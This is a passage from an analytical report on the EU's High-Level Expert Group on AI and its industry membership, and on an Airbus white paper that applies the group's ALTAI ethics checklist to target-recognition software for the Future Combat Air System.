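The group's later work is the strongest point in its favour. On 26 June 2019 it presented its second report, with 33 recommendations to EU institutions and national governments, according to the European Commission's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported in *Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence takes a position on sensitive issues* that the members had come out against mass surveillance, lethal weapons and the scoring of citizens. Smuha adds that the group asked the EU to explore binding regulation for the critical concerns in the Guidelines.

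Less than three months after publishing the Guidelines without red lines, the same people returned to several of the subjects on Metzinger and Bergmann's list and asked lawmakers to consider acting on them. Recommendations to lawmakers were arguably a better place to raise these subjects, because voluntary guidelines can't prohibit anything and a ban needs a parliament's backing. Metzinger himself wanted binding, democratically legitimate rules.

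The group's timetable is also hard to reconcile with the theory that industry used the ethics debate to buy time. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped work on regulation in November 2018 because it feared missing the deadline for the Guidelines, and that this suited DIGITALEUROPE. But the Commission's call had already scheduled the final recommendations for summer 2019, and the group delivered them on time. The interruption may have left less time to argue about their content.

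Members disagreed about the value of the content. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl had led the work on regulation together, and Pachl later told EUobserver that this part "ended up being a rather watered-down part of the overall report". In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Access Now acknowledged some progress but said the recommendations fell short of what human rights required. Asking the EU to *explore* binding rules is weaker than naming the uses it should ban. The AI Act now prohibits some forms of social scoring, which was on Metzinger and Bergmann's list, but that ban took effect almost six years after the Guidelines came out. It is unclear whether a firmer text in 2019 would have brought it forward.

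### Technology firms, manufacturers and Airbus

Bonefeld-Dahl did not discuss the red lines in her public statements. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), published the same day as the Guidelines, she called them a "breakthrough" by "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group", welcomed the planned trial of the assessment list and said companies needed "concrete and pragmatic guidance". She told WIRED that the work had been balanced and not tilted towards industry. In June, DIGITALEUROPE (2019) said it supported the overall approach but disagreed with some of the recommendations, which it did not specify. It wanted regulation to be proportionate to risk and to build on existing law.

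This position is coherent and resembles the AI Act's sorting of uses by risk. However, praising the group's diversity doesn't address the complaint about its balance, because a group can include every kind of member and still have four times as many from business as from civil society.

She also spoke for an association whose best-known members are Google, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook, so her statements are not evidence of what every company in the group thought. EUobserver's headline is about "Big Tech", but the 26 business representatives in its article include people from Airbus, BMW, the telecoms company Orange and Zalando. Google and IBM had seats of their own. Most of the other companies were European firms that bought AI or built it into something else, and their interests differed from Google's and from one another's. A ban on autonomous weapons could directly affect a defence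 manufacturer but would hardly affect an online retailer. That gives Airbus a conceivable motive, but it is not evidence that Airbus acted on it. No public statement by Airbus about the red lines has surfaced.

Manufacturers have since attracted criticism too. In June 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*, in The Next Web, reported anger at the Commission's choice of Siemens's chairman as its envoy for industrial AI, weeks after the company had, in the site's words, "helped gut the AI Act". In July 2025, Airbus was among more than 40 European companies that signed an open letter asking the Commission for a two-year pause in key obligations under the Act. The letter is evidence of Airbus's policy in 2025, but not of what Brunessaux argued for in the expert group.

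## Applying the checklist to a combat aircraft

Brunessaux is a named author of one substantial public text that uses the expert group's work. *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, by nine Airbus Defence and Space engineers (Azzano, Boria and colleagues), concerns the Future Combat Air System, which France, Germany and Spain planned as a new fighter, uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside it, and a data network connecting them. The paper tries out part of ALTAI, the group's self-assessment questionnaire, on software that would recognise targets.

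### The paper and its setting

The white paper is undated. It mentions the release of ALTAI in July 2020, and a set of slides summarising the work, the FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021), dates from April 2021, so the paper was finished between those dates.

The paper lists its nine authors alphabetically: Massimo Azzano, Sebastien Boria, Brunessaux, Bruno Carron, Alexis De Cacqueray, Sandra Gloeden, Florian Keisinger, Bernhard Krach and Soeren Mohrdieck. It doesn't identify who wrote which part, so the claims belong to all nine. Brunessaux may well have drafted the part on ALTAI, since he had sat in the group that wrote ALTAI. The nine describe themselves as a group that "self-organised" to set out its own views and experiences. The slides label the result an "Airbus White Paper", which puts it somewhere between a personal statement and a company position.

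Azzano and colleagues write that the expert group's members included "one representative from Airbus". Brunessaux co-wrote that description, so it adds a little to the case that his seat belonged to the company. The question remains open, since engineers may use "representative" loosely.

The setting was the FCAS Forum, which Airbus and the German research organisation Fraunhofer set up to discuss the programme's legal and ethical problems. Its participants came from the German defence and foreign ministries, universities, non-governmental organisations and the church. In the FCAS Forum's *Interview with Prof. Reimund Neugebauer, President of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, and Dirk Hoke*, Neugebauer said the panel met twice a year and published its minutes, and that its members were bound only by their conscience. Hoke, who then ran Airbus Defence and Space, said European industry had to be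 able to export the system, and that a 20-year project would be hard to carry out without public debate. Two of his senior FCAS managers were permanent members of the panel. Critics could speak at the forum, but it had no evident power to stop a design they disliked.

### From the trial checklist to ALTAI

More than 350 stakeholders took part in the 2019 trial of the Guidelines' assessment list, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The expert group then revised the questions and released the revised list, ALTAI, as a document and a web tool.

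To use the checklist, an organisation picks an AI system and works through the questions under each of the seven requirements. A "no" marks something the team should fix or justify, but it does not fail the system. Nobody outside the organisation has to check the answers. Wahl, in *AI High-Level Expert Group Publishes Ethics Checklist*, lists the people the group wanted to take part: developers, data scientists, lawyers, buyers, managers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. The nine Airbus authors, who call themselves engineers, were a narrower team and recommended involving many more functions in later rounds.

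The engineers put the number of questions at 131, but it is unclear which version they mean. In the white paper they attribute the figure to the "initial assessment list", meaning the 2019 trial version. On the forum's slides it appears in the part on ALTAI, beside five sample questions. One of these, on audits by independent third parties, matches the final 2020 wording in Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI*, so the engineers had seen at least some of the final questions. The white paper's attribution is more specific, so the figure probably refers to the trial list and was later copied to the slides.

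### Eight uses of AI and one assessment

Azzano and colleagues began by choosing eight uses of AI in FCAS. They considered the selection representative but not complete.

| Use | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Mission planning and execution | Plan a mission in advance and replan it in flight |
| Target detection, recognition and identification | Find possible targets and work out what they are |
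| Situational awareness | Combine information into one picture of the tactical situation |
| Flight guidance, navigation and control | Steer swarms of aircraft |
| Threat assessment and aiming analysis | Analyse threats and help to aim weapons |
| Cyber security and resilience | Detect anomalies and hostile activity in networks |
| Operator training | Help to train the people who run the system |
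| Reduced life cycle cost | Analyse production, maintenance and logistics data |

They thought the last three raised relatively few ethical problems, while some of the others could become critical without enough human control. But they rejected a strict division into acceptable and unacceptable uses because all eight depend on one another. In their descriptions, for example, the situational picture can go to a pilot's display or straight into automated functions such as mission planning. So if the recognition software mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, the error can enter the shared picture and change the flight plan before anyone has checked it.

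For the trial they selected target detection, recognition and identification, which belong to the first two steps of the military targeting cycle (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess). The software would not itself release a weapon. They then went through the questions for two of ALTAI's seven requirements, transparency and accountability, one at a time, adding comments and recommendations that the shortened public text leaves out. They concluded that around 90% of the questions were "totally applicable".

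### Three of the questions

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft films a road and its software sends the pilot of a nearby fighter a message identifying a vehicle under some trees as a missile launcher, with 92% confidence. The scene is invented, but the three questions below are on the forum's slides.

One question is whether the developers continuously survey users to find out if they understand the system's decisions. The developers would have to ask pilots, after simulator flights and real missions, what they took the 92% to mean. The figure is at most the chance that the label is right, and it doesn't account for the danger to the family in the house next door. Some pilots might read it as the chance that an attack is justified. If many did, the display would need changing, however accurate the software was.

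Another question is whether there are ways to inform users about the purpose, criteria and limitations of the system's decisions. A pilot would need to know, for example, that the developers trained the software mostly on summer images and that a wooden decoy can fool it. A pilot has no time to read this during an attack, so training and the display have to include it. The developers also have to discover the limitations first, which costs more than telling pilots about them.

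The checklist item on independent audits is the hardest to satisfy. An auditor would need the training data, the test results and the logs of past decisions, all of which would be useful to an enemy. A military testing authority with security clearance could do the audit, provided it did not answer to the people buying the aircraft. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a European Defence Agency white paper by a working group from industry, universities and defence ministries, also notes that military secrecy often conflicts with transparency.

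Azzano and colleagues do not say which questions did not apply. A plausible candidate is ALTAI's question about "redress by design" for people a system harms. Someone refused a loan can appeal, but no design feature can reverse a mistaken killing, even if the state compensates the family.

### Is ALTAI "fully applicable"?

The authors' evidence does not support the claim in their summary of "full applicability of ALTAI". They tested one use out of eight against two requirements out of seven, and about a tenth of the questions in that test did not fully apply. The forum's slides state more accurately that the engineers "partially applied" ALTAI and found that it gave valuable guidance.

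The five requirements left for later include human agency and oversight, and technical robustness and safety, which are arguably the two that matter most for a weapon system. Privacy or non-discrimination might also have scored below 90%, since ALTAI's questions on them were written with customers, patients and employees in mind, but only an assessment would show whether they do.

A high score on applicability is also easy to get. Almost any AI system has users who should understand it and records that someone could audit, so the two chosen chapters would probably fit a spam filter nearly as well. And a question can be relevant even if the answer to it is "no". Azzano and colleagues' 90% is the share of questions that applied. It doesn't measure how well the recognition software did on those questions or how trustworthy the aircraft would be, and FCAS was at too early a stage for them to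 test a finished product.

The checklist also leaves a legal gap. The paper explains that the law of armed conflict requires forces to distinguish combatants from civilians (distinction) and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military aim (proportionality). Software could have excellent logs, clear displays and regular audits and still misidentify too many school buses. The authors seem to have seen the problem, because they wanted a more detailed analysis of whether defence needs an extended or tailored ALTAI. The trial was worthwhile as a first exercise by engineers and produced concrete design questions, but it was wrong to describe the checklist as "fully applicable".

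### Their case for meaningful human control

The authors are more cautious in their list of unsolved problems than in their summary. They expect bias in the algorithms to be a significant challenge. They warn that ordinary deception can mislead even very good software, that politicians may give AI-generated analyses too much authority, and that faster decisions may escalate a fight because each side sees its window of opportunity shrinking. They also list situations for which nobody had yet defined human control, such as an armed uncrewed aircraft that loses its data link or comes across an unplanned target.

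Their answer is meaningful human control, the demand that people keep informed and effective control over the use of force. They distinguish three arrangements:

- With a human *in* the loop, the person decides and acts.
- With a human *on* the loop, the system decides and acts while a person watches and can intervene.
- With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene.

They want the first or the second at the important points in the design. They predict that individual functions will "almost inevitably" become more autonomous, but argue that Europe can still keep the overall system under the control of an informed and accountable operator.

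The second arrangement is the weak point. A supervisor who has two seconds to veto an attack, and sees only the software's own label, is nominally on the loop but controls very little. The paper acknowledges that human intervention slows decisions, and reports that FCAS's customers expect both faster decisions and human control. But it leaves the amount of control, which is the point in dispute, to whatever level is later "required and specified".

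### Autonomous weapons in the Guidelines and the AI Act

The expert group had addressed the subject in April 2019, among the critical concerns in its Guidelines. It described systems ranging from missiles that select their own targets to learning machines that decide whom, when and where to fight, and it feared an uncontrollable arms race. It supported a European Parliament resolution of September 2018 that asked for a common European position and for talks on an international ban on weapons without human control over critical functions such as selecting and engaging targets. The group did not itself call for a ban. In June 2019 it went further and took a stand against what Agence Europe called "lethal weapons", presumably meaning autonomous ones.

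Recognition software that leaves the decision to a pilot is compatible with all this. A system that selects and attacks a target unless a supervisor stops it may not be, depending on how much the supervisor knows and how long they have to intervene. The two texts also differ on the remedy. The group backed efforts towards binding rules, whereas Azzano and colleagues think autonomous weapons are hard to ban because nobody can define them unambiguously. They expect a binding international framework to take a decade or longer, and they recommend a conservative approach to autonomy in the meantime. States could avoid the problem of definition by forbidding attacks on people without human approval and leaving the wider category undefined. Brunessaux's name is on both texts, so they don't show which remedy he preferred.

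ALTAI is voluntary, and the AI Act's rules on human oversight and record-keeping are not compulsory for a combat aircraft. The Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. A company that also sold its recognition software for civilian rescue flights could not rely on the exclusion for that use. The law of armed conflict still applies to military use, and states must review the legality of new weapons.

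### What came after the white paper

The forum moved from questionnaires to software. At its March 2023 meeting, Thomas Grohs of Airbus and Wolfgang Koch of Fraunhofer reported on an "Ethical AI Demonstrator", which runs through military scenarios to make the ethical problems of AI tangible. They concentrated on object recognition, much the same use as in the white paper. According to the FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023), participants then debated whether an AI must understand a legal rule or only produce results that comply with it. They also heard why IEEE 7000, a civilian engineering standard for ethical design, might not fully suit FCAS, a problem it would share with ALTAI.

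Someone at the meeting offered the Patriot air defence system as reassurance, saying it had used highly automated functions for 30 years without raising significant questions. It is a poor example, because Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot's human crew fired.

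In May 2025 the European Defence Agency published the working group's white paper. Bruno Carron was one of its 16 authors and Alexis De Cacqueray was a contributor, so two of the nine FCAS authors continued to work on the subject. Brunessaux is in neither list. The working group briefly describes the FCAS paper among relevant activities and also mentions AI4DEF, an EU-funded project that set out to produce a defence version of ALTAI.

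The method in the European Defence Agency's paper is closer to ordinary engineering than ALTAI is. A project team lists the risks of its AI system before the critical design review, ties each risk to measurable properties, builds in countermeasures, and then tests in trials whether they worked. Controllability, which includes meaningful human control, is one of the properties. The trials can show whether a team's answer to a relevant question is satisfactory, at least if the team can find good measures. The paper does not bind governments, though. It also forecasts, without recommending it, that military systems will become more autonomous, with humans in, on and out of the loop, whereas the FCAS paper had favoured stopping at "on".

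On 8 June 2026 France and Germany abandoned the joint fighter after Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault failed to agree, as AFP reported in Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*. According to Janes, joint work was to continue on the six other parts of FCAS, including the uncrewed aircraft, the sensors and the data network, so Linnemann (2026) overstates the case in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge* by calling the programme history. In July the Franco-German Defence and Security Council (2026) promised a common European standard that would let fighters and uncrewed aircraft from different countries work together.

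Germany has not chosen a replacement. In June, Airbus and seven other companies formed an alliance, Team Gen 6, to build one. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, expects a decision by the end of March 2027, according to the aviation site aero.de (*Pistorius*, 2026). The main options are building a new fighter or joining GCAP, the British, Italian and Japanese programme. The works council at Airbus's Manching site rejects GCAP and wants a German-led aircraft to fly by 2032, according to *Γερμανία* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026).

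An uncrewed aircraft or a different fighter would also need target recognition, so the trial that Brunessaux and his colleagues began could still be useful to whoever builds the next system. But no completed assessment of the other five requirements has surfaced, and the design that the nine authors hoped to influence no longer exists in the form they described.
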